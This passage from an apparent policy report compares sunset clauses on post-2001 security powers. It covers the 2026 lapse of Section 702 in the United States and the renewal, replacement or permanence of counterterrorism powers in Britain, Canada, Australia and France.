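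Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was first due to expire on December 31, 2012. Congress extended it for five years without changes, by 301 to 118 in the House and 73 to 23 in the Senate. After a further short extension, Congress renewed it in January 2018 until the end of 2023, by 256 to 164 and 65 to 34. In December 2023, Congress used the annual defense bill to extend it by four months. In April 2024, Congress renewed it for two years, by 273 to 147 and 60 to 34, after an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

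These votes changed the program but did not end it. Congress has amended the law mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2018 Congress required written search procedures consistent with the Constitution. In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required more training and oversight at the FBI. The 2024 act also widened the power by adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and covering more kinds of company.

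FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The expiry date can explain only part of the drop, because the 2024 act largely wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had.

The two-year renewal of Section 702 ran out on April 20, 2026, and a first extension carried the section to the end of that month. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until April 2029, in a package that would also bar the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Cato Institute (2026) expected the Senate to ignore that bill and pass a 45-day extension instead. A second extension followed, to June 12. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House package.

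The next extension failed largely because of a dispute over one appointment. Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. House Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte kept the post. On June 11 Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent job, but this did not secure an extension, News From The States reported. The same day the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill contained no warrant requirement, according to Locke Step. On June 12 the repeal took effect automatically.

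Neither chamber had decided that Section 702 did more harm than good. The repeal can be counted as an early lapse by those who think the program valuable, or as the belated end of a harmful measure by those who think it abusive, but either way it had little to do with what eighteen years of operation had revealed.

### Why collection continued after the repeal

The repeal ended the law without ending the surveillance. The mechanism works in five steps:

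1. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' data and search the database, but it does not ask the court to approve each target.
2. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to one year. It gave its latest approval on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University that campaigns for changes to the law.
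3. With that approval, the government sends directives to phone and internet companies, which must then hand over the communications.
4. The 2008 act contains a transition clause. Any "order, authorization, or directive" in force on the day of repeal continues until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.
5. The old rules also continue to apply to those directives. The court still supervises, companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the government can ask the court to force a company to comply. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

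Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, nine months after the repeal. The PATRIOT Act's transition clause protected particular investigations that were already open, while this one protects an entire program. Because the court approved procedures rather than individual targets, agencies can presumably keep adding new targets.

Two senior Democrats questioned this reading in June. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saying that no court had tested it. Senator Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, said that companies had warned Congress in 2024 that the certification would not be enough for them.

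Himes overstated his case. In 2008 Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued under the Protect America Act, which had since expired, and the surveillance court ruled that the directive was still valid. That act's transition clause had very similar wording to the one at issue here. The Congressional Research Service notes that a review court upheld the result but did not address whether the lower court still had authority after the act expired. A company could therefore still argue that point.

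The practical worry was that companies would hesitate. A former intelligence official told Nextgov/FCW, in a report that Defense One (2026) carried, that collection would continue lawfully but that providers might find themselves in an "odd legal space". Glenn Gerstell, once the NSA's chief lawyer, said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that Congress could have avoided it with no downside. Section 702 had lapsed once before, for a matter of hours in April 2024, and the campaign group Demand Progress quotes the legal publication *Lawfare* as finding no public report of a gap in collection.

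The best evidence on the 2026 lapse comes from Clayton, who was Director of National Intelligence by then. He testified in November that it had caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites *The Intercept*. Clayton wanted the law renewed and so had reason to report any damage, which makes his admission fairly credible. But the number of communications could hold steady even if a valuable source disappeared. He also argued for a prompt renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate.

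His testimony fits poorly with a letter in which he, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned congressional leaders that any delay would put American lives at risk. The warning makes more sense if applied to March, when the certification runs out. After that, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In a letter of June 6, before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to identify alternative methods of collection and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had also begun the original program on presidential authority.

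### Where renewal stands in December 2026

With collection continuing, the pressure on Congress eased. A month after the repeal, Roll Call reported in *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) that lawmakers were in no hurry to act. The subject came back after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gave the program's supporters a reason to act before the new Congress meets on January 3. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes told *The Hill* "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it.

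They plan to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said there is no time for a separate surveillance bill, but an amendment to the defense bill could pass in time. As of late October, neither chamber's version contained Section 702, so negotiators would have to add it to the final text. Warner thinks attaching it to some larger bill is the only way to renew it this year. Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubts a renewal this year is realistic, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes using the defense bill.

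Opponents object mainly to the procedure. Members of Congress cannot amend a final negotiated text, so anyone who wants a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense bill. In a letter of November 12, more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the bill. They also wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, that AI tools have made it cheaper and easier for the government to analyze Americans' data at scale. If they are right, renewing the old wording would give the government more power than it did in 2008. Senator Ron Wyden, the program's best-known critic in Congress, told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

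Congress would also be voting without some of the most useful evidence, because the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion is still secret. The opinion reportedly objects to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The administration missed a September deadline for declassifying it (Baratta 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Most members also lacked important evidence when they extended Section 215 in 2011.

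As of early December, Section 702 remains repealed. The three officials asked Congress to act by December 9, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, dated December 4, still treats Section 702's inclusion in the defense bill as undecided. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports growing anxiety among key lawmakers that the defense bill could fail for the first time in decades, because of divisions over the Iran war and a proposed budget of more than $1 trillion. Negotiators are considering attaching it to the stopgap funding bill that Congress needs by December 11.

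If none of this works, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires. Supporters of an early renewal say that might be too little time to get new court orders. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center disagrees, saying that filing for a new certification automatically extends the old one until the court rules.

### Two measures without a real expiry

Bush proclaimed a national emergency on September 14, 2001, under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The proclamation activated standby powers in other laws, chiefly to call up reservists and to keep service members past the end of their contracts. An emergency under the act ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, so on paper its term is shorter than that of any surveillance power described above. Bush and each of his successors have continued it every year with a notice that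 is a few paragraphs long and needs no one else's approval.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional, and Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two-thirds. A resolution can still succeed if the president agrees to it, and in April 2023 President Biden signed one ending the Covid-19 emergency. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress has mostly not done so.

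The Authorization for Use of Military Force has no end date. Congress passed it on September 14, 2001, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, and Bush signed it four days later. It names no enemy or place, and it lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored the people who did.

Presidents have relied on the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force for the war in Afghanistan, for detention at Guantánamo Bay and, from 2014, for the war against the Islamic State, a group that had publicly broken with al-Qaeda. In 2016, congressional researchers found that presidents had cited it for operations in fourteen countries. The authorization stayed in force after American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021.

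Some members of Congress have since tried to give the 2001 authorization an end date. In June 2017 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Barbara Lee, who had cast the only vote against the authorization, to repeal it after 240 days. House leaders removed the amendment before it reached a floor vote. That September the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside a similar proposal from Rand Paul, which would have repealed the authorization after six months.

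In December 2025 Congress used the defense bill to repeal the 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorizations, fourteen years after American forces withdrew from the 2003 Iraq war. Supporters of the PATRIOT Act powers and Section 702 had to win a majority by a fixed date to renew them. The 2001 authorization has no expiry date, so its opponents need a majority to end it, and probably a two-thirds majority if the president objects.

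### End dates, renewals and present status

| Measure | Original end date | Renewals | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions | December 31, 2005 | Two short extensions to March 2006 | Permanent since March 2006 |
| Section 215 (business records), Section 206 (roving wiretaps) and the lone wolf power | December 31, 2005 | Two short extensions, then 2006, 2009, 2010, February and May 2011, 2015 and 2019 | Lapsed March 15, 2020, except for older investigations |
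| Bulk telephone records program | None of its own; relied on Section 215 from 2006 | Court orders about every ninety days | Ended November 2015; NSA had stopped using the replacement by early 2019 |
| Protect America Act | 180 days, to February 2008 | One extension of fifteen days | Expired February 2008; Section 702 replaced it in July |
| Section 702 | December 31, 2012 | 2012, 2017 (short), 2018, 2023 (short), 2024 and twice in April 2026 | Repealed June 12, 2026; collection may continue until March 17, 2027 |
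| National emergency of September 14, 2001 | One year, unless the president continues it | Every year, by presidential notice | In force |
| 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force | None | None needed | In force |

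## What happened to temporary security powers in Britain, Canada, Australia and France after 2001

Britain, Canada, Australia and France also put end dates on security powers after 2001. Separating four outcomes makes their records easier to compare. A power ended if it lapsed or the legislature repealed it, and nothing took its place. Legislators renewed a power if they gave it a later end date, and made it permanent if they removed the date. They replaced it if they dropped it and enacted something similar, usually under a new name. Replacements are the hardest to judge, because a milder successor is a partial success for the expiry date, while one that does the same thing to more people is closer to a continuation of the old power.

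### Britain: indefinite detention and the Belmarsh judgment

In the autumn of 2001 British ministers suspected some foreign residents of terrorism but lacked evidence they could use in a criminal court. A 1996 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights also barred them from deporting anyone to a country where that person risked torture. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act let the Home Secretary detain such people without charge or time limit. This required the government to declare a public emergency and suspend part of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. No other European state did so after September 11. The bill reached the House of Commons on November 12 and became law on December 14. MPs had about sixteen hours to debate more than 120 clauses.

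The detention power would expire after fifteen months unless Parliament renewed it, which it could do for up to a year at a time but not past November 10, 2006. The act also required a committee of senior politicians to review it and report within two years. Any part of the act that the committee named would lapse six months after the report unless both Houses debated the report.

In December 2003 the committee specified the whole act for debate in Parliament and called on the government to replace the detention power urgently. Both Houses held a debate, which was all the act required, and in March 2004 Parliament renewed the power for a second time, for another year.

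Ministers held sixteen men under the power, several of them at Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. The men could leave if another country would take them, and two did.

On December 16, 2004, the Law Lords, who then formed Britain's highest court, ruled for the detainees by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that an emergency existed, though Lord Hoffmann did not. The majority objected mainly that the detention power made little sense as a response to the emergency, because British citizens suspected of the same plots stayed free and a foreign suspect who left the country could continue plotting abroad. They found the power disproportionate and discriminatory.

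British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the ruling did not release anyone. But the power was due to expire on March 14, 2005, and keeping it would have meant asking Parliament to renew what the highest court had just condemned. The government chose to replace it instead. A ruling against a permanent law would also have embarrassed ministers, but they could have taken much longer to respond.

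### Control orders and the notices that followed

The replacement was the control order, which let the Home Secretary restrict a suspect at home with curfews, electronic tags, and limits on visitors, phones and travel. The bill passed in seventeen days. The two Houses sent it back and forth in a final sitting of more than thirty hours, largely because the Lords wanted the law to expire after a year. Ministers refused but accepted annual renewal.

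Control orders were less severe than imprisonment, but they could also be imposed on British citizens, whom the earlier power had not covered.

Parliament renewed control orders six times, from 2006 to 2011. Members could accept or reject a renewal order but not amend it, and the Commons normally limits such debates to ninety minutes. In all, 52 people were subject to control orders. Judges changed the system more than the annual votes did. In 2007 the Law Lords ruled that an eighteen-hour curfew amounted to detention, and in 2009 they ruled that a suspect must be told enough of the case against him to answer it.

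Britain's coalition government, which took office in 2010, abolished control orders in December 2011. It replaced them with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), which a minister imposes on a named person by notice. The new notices lasted two years at most and could not force a suspect to move to another town. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015 and raised the maximum to five years in 2021. It made both changes through ordinary legislation, so a review of the renewal votes alone would miss them.

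The powers also came up for renewal every five years instead of every year. In October 2016 the Commons approved the first renewal without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). A minister signed the next renewal, the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* (2021), six days before the powers would have expired, extending them until December 13, 2026.

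Parliament has now renewed these powers a third time. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) included an information paragraph on the draft order in October but did not list it among the measures deserving the special attention of the House. The government published the final order on November 27. A minister can make such an order only after both Houses approve the draft, and each order can last at most five years, so the next expiry date can be no later than December 2031.

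Very few people are subject to the notices. Three were in force at the end of November 2024, all on British citizens, according to UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2024 to 30 November 2024)* (2025). A year later two were in force, and ministers had issued no new ones in the previous three months, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures*. Such light use limits the harm, but it also gives most members of Parliament little reason to spend time on the renewal.

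However, the model has spread to threats from foreign powers. A draft legal aid order from UK Parliament (2026) covers people under a similar kind of notice for those threats.

### A British power that ended

One British power did end at its expiry date. In 2006 Parliament doubled the time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 14 days to 28. The government had asked for 90 days and lost the vote. The longer limit needed renewal every year, and Parliament renewed it in 2007, 2008 and 2009. In 2010 the new coalition government asked for a renewal of only six months while it reviewed the law, and in January 2011 it let the limit fall back to 14 days.

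Police had held eleven people for more than 14 days, none of them after 2007. Ministers kept draft bills ready to restore the 28-day limit in an emergency, which probably made the decision easier. The old limit also came back automatically, without a new law. This is a clear example of a sunset clause working, although it depended on a change of government and on the police having largely stopped using the power.

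### Canada: a lapse that lasted six years

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 created two temporary powers. An investigative hearing let a judge order someone to answer questions about a terrorist offense, though prosecutors could not use the answers against that person. Preventive arrest let police detain a suspect, generally for up to 72 hours, and ask a judge to impose conditions on the suspect's release. The powers would expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament voted to extend them.

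Officials had hardly used either power. Prosecutors sought one investigative hearing, in the 1985 Air India bombing case. The Supreme Court upheld the power in 2004, but the hearing never took place. Police made no preventive arrests.

Before the deadline, a House subcommittee recommended extending the powers for five years with a narrower form of investigative hearing, and a Senate committee recommended three years. The minority Conservative government asked for three. On February 27, 2007, the House of Commons rejected the extension by 159 to 124, and the powers expired a few days later. The Liberals, who had written the law while in government, voted against the extension along with the other opposition parties.

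This was a rare case of a legislature voting to let counterterrorism powers expire. Nobody had been preventively arrested, so the vote did not rest on a finding that the powers had caused harm. A trial period cannot settle the argument over a power if nobody uses it. Opponents could say that the country had managed without the powers, and supporters could say that the lack of use showed restraint.

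The government tried to restore the powers, but three bills failed before a fourth passed the House on April 24, 2013, by 183 to 93, this time with Liberal support. The vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police arrested two men over a plot to derail a passenger train. The police had made those arrests without the expired powers, which was an argument against restoring them, but the arrests also made the threat vivid.

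The 2013 law had its own five-year expiry clause. In 2015, after two attacks on soldiers in October 2014, Parliament made preventive arrest easier to use and raised the maximum detention to seven days. A 2019 law, passed under a Liberal government, raised the threshold for preventive arrest again, renewed the power for five years and repealed investigative hearings.

Both powers lapsed after the 2007 vote, and the 2013 law restored them. Parliament later repealed investigative hearings, while preventive arrest remained on a renewable term in 2019. For drafters, the Canadian case suggests that letting a power lapse does end it but does not necessarily prevent its return, so any assessment of the 2007 vote should also consider the 2013 law.

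### Australia: ASIO's questioning powers

Australia probably has the longest record of repeated extensions. In 2003, its domestic intelligence agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), gained the power to make people answer questions and to detain them during questioning. The bill took fifteen months to pass because the Labor Party, then in opposition, resisted it. *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (A Sense of Place Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, now the Labor prime minister, called the proposals "draconian" at the time.

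The first term was three years. Parliament then extended the powers as follows:

- In 2006, to July 2016.
- In 2014, to September 2018.
- In 2018 and again in 2019, by one year each time.
- In 2020, to September 2025, with a rewritten law.
- In 2025, by eighteen months.
- In 2026, for three years from the start of a new law.

ASIO obtained sixteen questioning warrants between 2003 and 2010 and then none for the rest of the 2010s. It never used the power to detain. In 2012 the official who reviews Australia's security laws, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended repealing the detention power. Parliament extended it in 2014, as the Islamic State was drawing Australian recruits to Syria and Iraq, and did not remove it until 2020. The 2020 law also lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 and extended questioning to espionage and foreign interference.

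The 2025 extension shows how an expiry date can reduce scrutiny. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security decided not to seek evidence on the bill, citing its limited effect and the short time left before the powers expired (*Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025*, 2025). This was understandable, because the eighteen-month extension was meant to allow a full inquiry into a second bill, which would make the powers permanent.

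That second bill is the nearest Australia has come to abolishing an expiry date. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security reported on it in February 2026 and made four recommendations for stronger safeguards (*PJCIS Media Release*, 2026). In June the government dropped its plan to make the powers permanent after public and parliamentary opposition (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded*, 2026).

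The bill passed on August 20 with a three-year term. Caldron Pool's *The Senate Just Supercharged the ASIO Surveillance State Despite Free-Speech Warnings* gives the Senate vote as 26 to 15. It also quotes Senator Alex Antic saying that the bill removed the expiry date. This conflicts with the other accounts, and he was probably describing the bill's earlier text.

Opponents kept the expiry date but failed to stop the power from being broadened. ASIO can now question adults about sabotage, attacks on defense systems, the promotion of communal violence and serious threats to the border. Even people who are not suspects must answer, and refusing can lead to up to five years in prison. Legislators who accepted the three-year term as a compromise agreed to this broader power in return for another vote on it.

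### Australia: control orders and preventative detention

After the London bombings of July 2005, Australia copied the British control order and added preventative detention, which lets police hold a person briefly without charge to stop an attack or protect evidence. Both powers were due to expire after ten years, in December 2015, but Parliament extended them to September 2018 and then to September 2021.

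Parliament then extended the powers three more times in quick succession. In 2021 it added fifteen months. That October the joint committee recommended keeping the powers until 2025 with more safeguards, but the government first asked for only twelve more months, to December 2023 (Torrens 2022, *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment (AFP Powers and Other Matters) Bill 2022*). A 2023 bill then extended the powers for three years, to December 7, 2026.

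The short extensions had some effect, as the renewals of Section 702 did in the United States. After the 2023 changes, only the Federal Court could issue control orders and only superior court judges could issue preventative detention orders, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction*.

Use of the powers varied widely. Courts made only two control orders in the first nine years, but more after 2014, as police dealt with people who had tried to join the fighting in Syria and, later, with prisoners finishing terrorism sentences. The federal police had not used preventative detention by the time of the 2021 review, but state police had, under state laws that allowed longer detention. New South Wales held three people in September 2014, and Victoria held one in 2015. The New South Wales power has its own expiry date, December 16, 2026, according to AustLII's text of the *Terrorism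 (Police Powers) Act 2002*.

A related set of federal powers to stop and search people and seize property had the same expiry date in 2023. In 2021 the joint committee noted that police had never used these powers but still recommended extending them as an "important part" of the counterterrorism framework, according to Parliament of Australia's *Consideration of the Bill*. The committee could be right that a rarely needed power is still worth having. But if evaluators treat use as evidence of need and never count non-use against a power, they can hardly ever recommend letting it expire.

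The latest renewal extends control orders, preventative detention and several other powers until December 7, 2029. Attorney-General Rowland and Home Affairs Minister Burne (2026) called the powers "critical" when they introduced the bill. The opposition said it would not oppose the bill in the House, although Leeser (2026), in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026; Second Reading*, pointed out that it also created new warrant powers. Another opposition member, Andrew Wallace, complained that the government had "allowed time to run down" and then expected Parliament to approve major changes.

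A counterterrorism bill had passed by November 20, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026). It was almost certainly the bill to extend control orders and preventative detention, which were then due to expire in just over two weeks. That would be their sixth extension. Neither power has become permanent, but both have existed for about twenty-one years.

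### France: from emergency to ordinary law

On November 13, 2015, attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written during the Algerian war. The law let officials order house arrests and search homes without a judge's approval. A government can declare such an emergency for only twelve days, and Parliament must vote to extend it.

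Parliament extended the emergency six times. The votes in the National Assembly, which has 577 members, were as follows:

| Month of the vote | Length of the extension | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Three months | 551 | 6 |
| February 2016 | Three months | 212 | 31 |
| May 2016 | Two months | 46 | 20 |
| July 2016 | Six months | 489 | 26 |
| December 2016 | To July 15, 2017 | 288 | 32 |
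| July 2017 | To November 1, 2017 | 137 | 13 |

The first extension of France's state of emergency took three days from bill to final vote. Fewer than seventy members voted on the May 2016 extension, and the emergency looked close to its end. On July 14 Hollande said it would stop later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week Parliament had extended the emergency for another six months. Frequent expiry dates gave France many chances to end the emergency, but a single attack could lead Parliament to extend it again.

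French officials carried out more than 4,400 searches during the state of emergency and put more than 400 people under house arrest. Very few of the searches led to terrorism prosecutions. A parliamentary inquiry found in July 2016 that the emergency had some effect at first but that the effect quickly faded. Officials also used the powers for other purposes, such as putting 24 environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference of late 2015.

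President Emmanuel Macron, elected in May 2017, wanted to end the emergency without losing its main tools. The Assembly approved a new counterterrorism law in October 2017 by 415 to 127, and the emergency ended on November 1, two days after Macron signed it. The law moved four powers into ordinary law:

- Officials could set up security perimeters around events and places at risk.
- They could close places of worship that promoted terrorism.
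- They could restrict a suspect's movements, in place of house arrest.
- They could search homes, but now only with a judge's permission.

The new versions were milder. Restrictions on movement had to let a suspect live a normal family and working life, and the area he was confined to had to be at least as large as his town. The need for a judge's permission also limited home searches, and officials made only a handful in the first year. But the new powers applied in normal times, whereas the emergency powers had depended on a declared emergency that Parliament had to keep extending.

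The four powers were due to expire on December 31, 2020. Parliament extended them to July 31, 2021, because the Covid-19 pandemic had left too little time to debate their future. A law of July 30, 2021 then made all four permanent. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down a provision that would have let officials restrict some released prisoners for up to two years, but it did not overturn the permanence of the powers.

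France is therefore the clearest example of temporary powers becoming permanent, though they were softened first. People who consider the emergency searches the main abuse can reasonably call this a success, because a judge now has to approve each one. Those who object to officials restricting people they cannot convict have less reason to, since that power was still in force six years after the first declaration, with no end date.

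### Outcomes in the four countries

| Power | Ended | Renewed | Made permanent | Replaced by something similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: detention of foreign suspects (2001) | March 2005 | 2003, 2004 | – | Control orders, 2005 |
| Britain: control orders (2005) | December 2011 | Every year from 2006 to 2011 | – | TPIMs, 2011 |
| Britain: TPIMs (2011) | – | 2016, 2021, 2026 | – | – |
| Britain: 28-day detention before charge (2006) | January 2011 | 2007, 2008, 2009, 2010 | – | – |
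| Canada: investigative hearings (2001) | 2007, and again by repeal in 2019 | – | – | Restored in 2013 |
| Canada: preventive arrest (2001) | 2007 | New five-year term in 2019 | – | Restored in 2013 |
| Australia: ASIO questioning (2003) | Detention power only, 2020 | 2006, 2014, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2025, 2026 | Government proposal dropped in June 2026 | Rewritten law, 2020 |
| Australia: control orders and preventative detention (2005) | – | 2014, 2018, 2021, 2022, 2023 and, almost certainly, 2026 | – | – |
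| France: state of emergency (2015) | November 2017 | Six times, 2015 to 2017 | – | Four powers in ordinary law, 2017 |
| France: the four powers of 2017 | – | December 2020 | July 2021 | – |

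## Why temporary powers persist, why some end, and what carries over to AI

In these five countries, Canada's investigative hearings and preventive arrest were the only security powers to lapse at their first expiry date, and Parliament brought both back six years later. Legislators extended all the other expiring powers at least once, for periods ranging from days to a decade. Many of those extensions were probably right, because the powers were useful. But legislators also extended powers that official reviewers had already rejected, and several pressures help explain why.

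### Why renewal is the easier vote

A legislator who votes to end a counterterrorism power risks being blamed for a later attack, whether or not the power could have prevented it. Renewing a harmful power carries less political risk, because the harm usually falls on a few people whom most voters never hear about. By March 2011 the British government had decided to abolish control orders, but a minister still asked Parliament to renew them. The minister conceded that the orders were imperfect and called it "irresponsible" to let them lapse before a replacement was ready, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (2011).

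A minister who sincerely believed in control orders would have used the same words, so we can't tell from the debate whether the motive was fear of blame or conviction. The Australian government's reasoning was more telling in 2014, when it extended ASIO's questioning and detention powers on the ground that agencies needed "all tools that could be required" (quoted in Blackbourn and McGarrity 2016, *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*). Almost any power would pass that test, since it could be required one day. But fear of blame did not stop Canada's opposition parties in 2007, or the House Democrats who blocked Section 702 in June 2026 because they distrusted the acting Director of National Intelligence.

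Agencies and their suppliers may also come to depend on a power, as Collingridge would have expected, but the security record supports this only modestly. The Trump administration asked Congress to make the telephone records authority permanent after the NSA had stopped using it, which looks like an attempt to keep the option open. Britain's plan to replace control orders came with more money for the police and the Security Service, which may have eased the change. But ASIO never sought a detention warrant, and Australian federal police never used their stop-and-search powers, so nobody's job depended on either. Both powers still survived several expiry dates. Suppliers hardly appear in this history, except as phone and internet companies that complied with legal orders.

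Poor information probably matters more. The committee that considered Britain's terrorism notices before their 2016 renewal spent 32 minutes on them. Jessie Blackbourn, a legal researcher writing for PSA Parliaments, reports that the government published figures on the notices' use an hour and a half before the committee met. Opposition members seemed not to have seen them, and nobody gave the committee any evidence on whether the notices worked. Only thirteen MPs attended the debate on the first renewal of control orders, and four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in the 2003 debate on indefinite detention.

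The Lords sometimes took renewal seriously. Members forced votes on control orders in 2009 and 2010, despite the convention that the House does not defeat such orders, and the government won the 2010 vote by only 57 to 49.

In the United States, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, recommended that the president bear the burden of showing that each expiring PATRIOT Act power materially improved security and had adequate supervision, according to EPIC, a privacy group. FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act* describes a file that Senator Jon Kyl released before the first deadline, which recorded that the Justice Department had still not supplied the comprehensive report on those powers that Congress needed. Secrecy is only part of the problem, because the British figures were public and the members who had to vote still did not use them.

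The main advantage of an expiry date is that opponents of a power need only block its renewal. Attaching the renewal to a bill that must pass removes that advantage. A member who would vote against a surveillance power on its own has to weigh it against soldiers' pay when the same bill covers both. British and Australian governments got a similar result with renewal orders that MPs could not amend, and with bills introduced so late that the powers would have lapsed immediately if MPs had rejected them.

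Spending can also continue after its authorization expires. Congress often passes an authorization that recommends how much to spend on a program for a fixed number of years, and it is supposed to renew the authorization before voting more money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began and matched 512 of them to $494 billion in spending for 2026. House and Senate rules restrict such spending, but Congress has often waived them.

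The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* reports that 49 percent of these authorizations had expired at least ten years earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. Nearly two-thirds of the $516 billion went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier.

An agency can keep its legal powers after its spending authorization expires, because the laws that create it and define its work are usually separate. These figures are therefore evidence about a weaker kind of expiry date, one that legislators can ignore without consequence. They would probably also ignore a sunset clause that covered only the recommended budget of an AI licensing office.

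### The dispute over the ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers last. He argued that the US government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Its powers shrank after each crisis, but never to their earlier level. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, and Econlib applies it to surveillance after September 11. The Independent Institute's summary of the book adds that each crisis eroded the traditional barriers to the growth of government.

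Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the ratchet theory has no mechanism to explain why powers would rise but not fall. They also find it implausible that rational people would consent to powers on these terms. Presumably, anyone who expected an emergency power to stay would grant less of it. Posner and Vermeule argue that the growth of executive power more plausibly comes from long-term changes in technology and population, and note that individual rights may have grown over the same period. Even a real ratchet need not be bad, in their view, because sometimes the status quo should change.

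The renewals since 2003 partly answer this. Fear of blame, inattention and bundled votes all push legislators toward extending temporary powers, and nothing pushes as strongly toward letting them lapse. On the point about rationality, respondents to Underhill and Ayres's survey thought Congress would be less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had a sunset clause. People who believe that may well consent to powers they would otherwise refuse.

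Other parts of the objection still stand. Britain raised its limit on detention without charge from 14 days to 28 and then returned to 14, which a strict ratchet would not allow. Surveillance also grew partly because people moved their lives onto phones and the internet. In Vermeule's (2008) more useful framing, executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and the issue is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Answering that requires judging how useful each power is, which a list of renewals doesn't show.

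Statistical tests have not settled whether temporary powers persist. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* measured US regulatory restrictions related to Covid-19 and found that they grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. Both periods end during the pandemic, so these figures show only that rules accumulated during the crisis. Testing for a ratchet effect, in which the rules outlast the crisis, would require following them for several years afterward.

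Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concludes that expiry dates make matters worse in counterterrorism. Berman argues that supporters assume the crisis will have passed by the expiry date and overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. Because a sunset clause helps a law to pass, legislators who insist on one help to enact the excesses they fear, and the later review does not correct them. In the model's terms, Berman thinks that s is high and that sunsets raise the chance of passage, and an expiry date does net harm when both are true.

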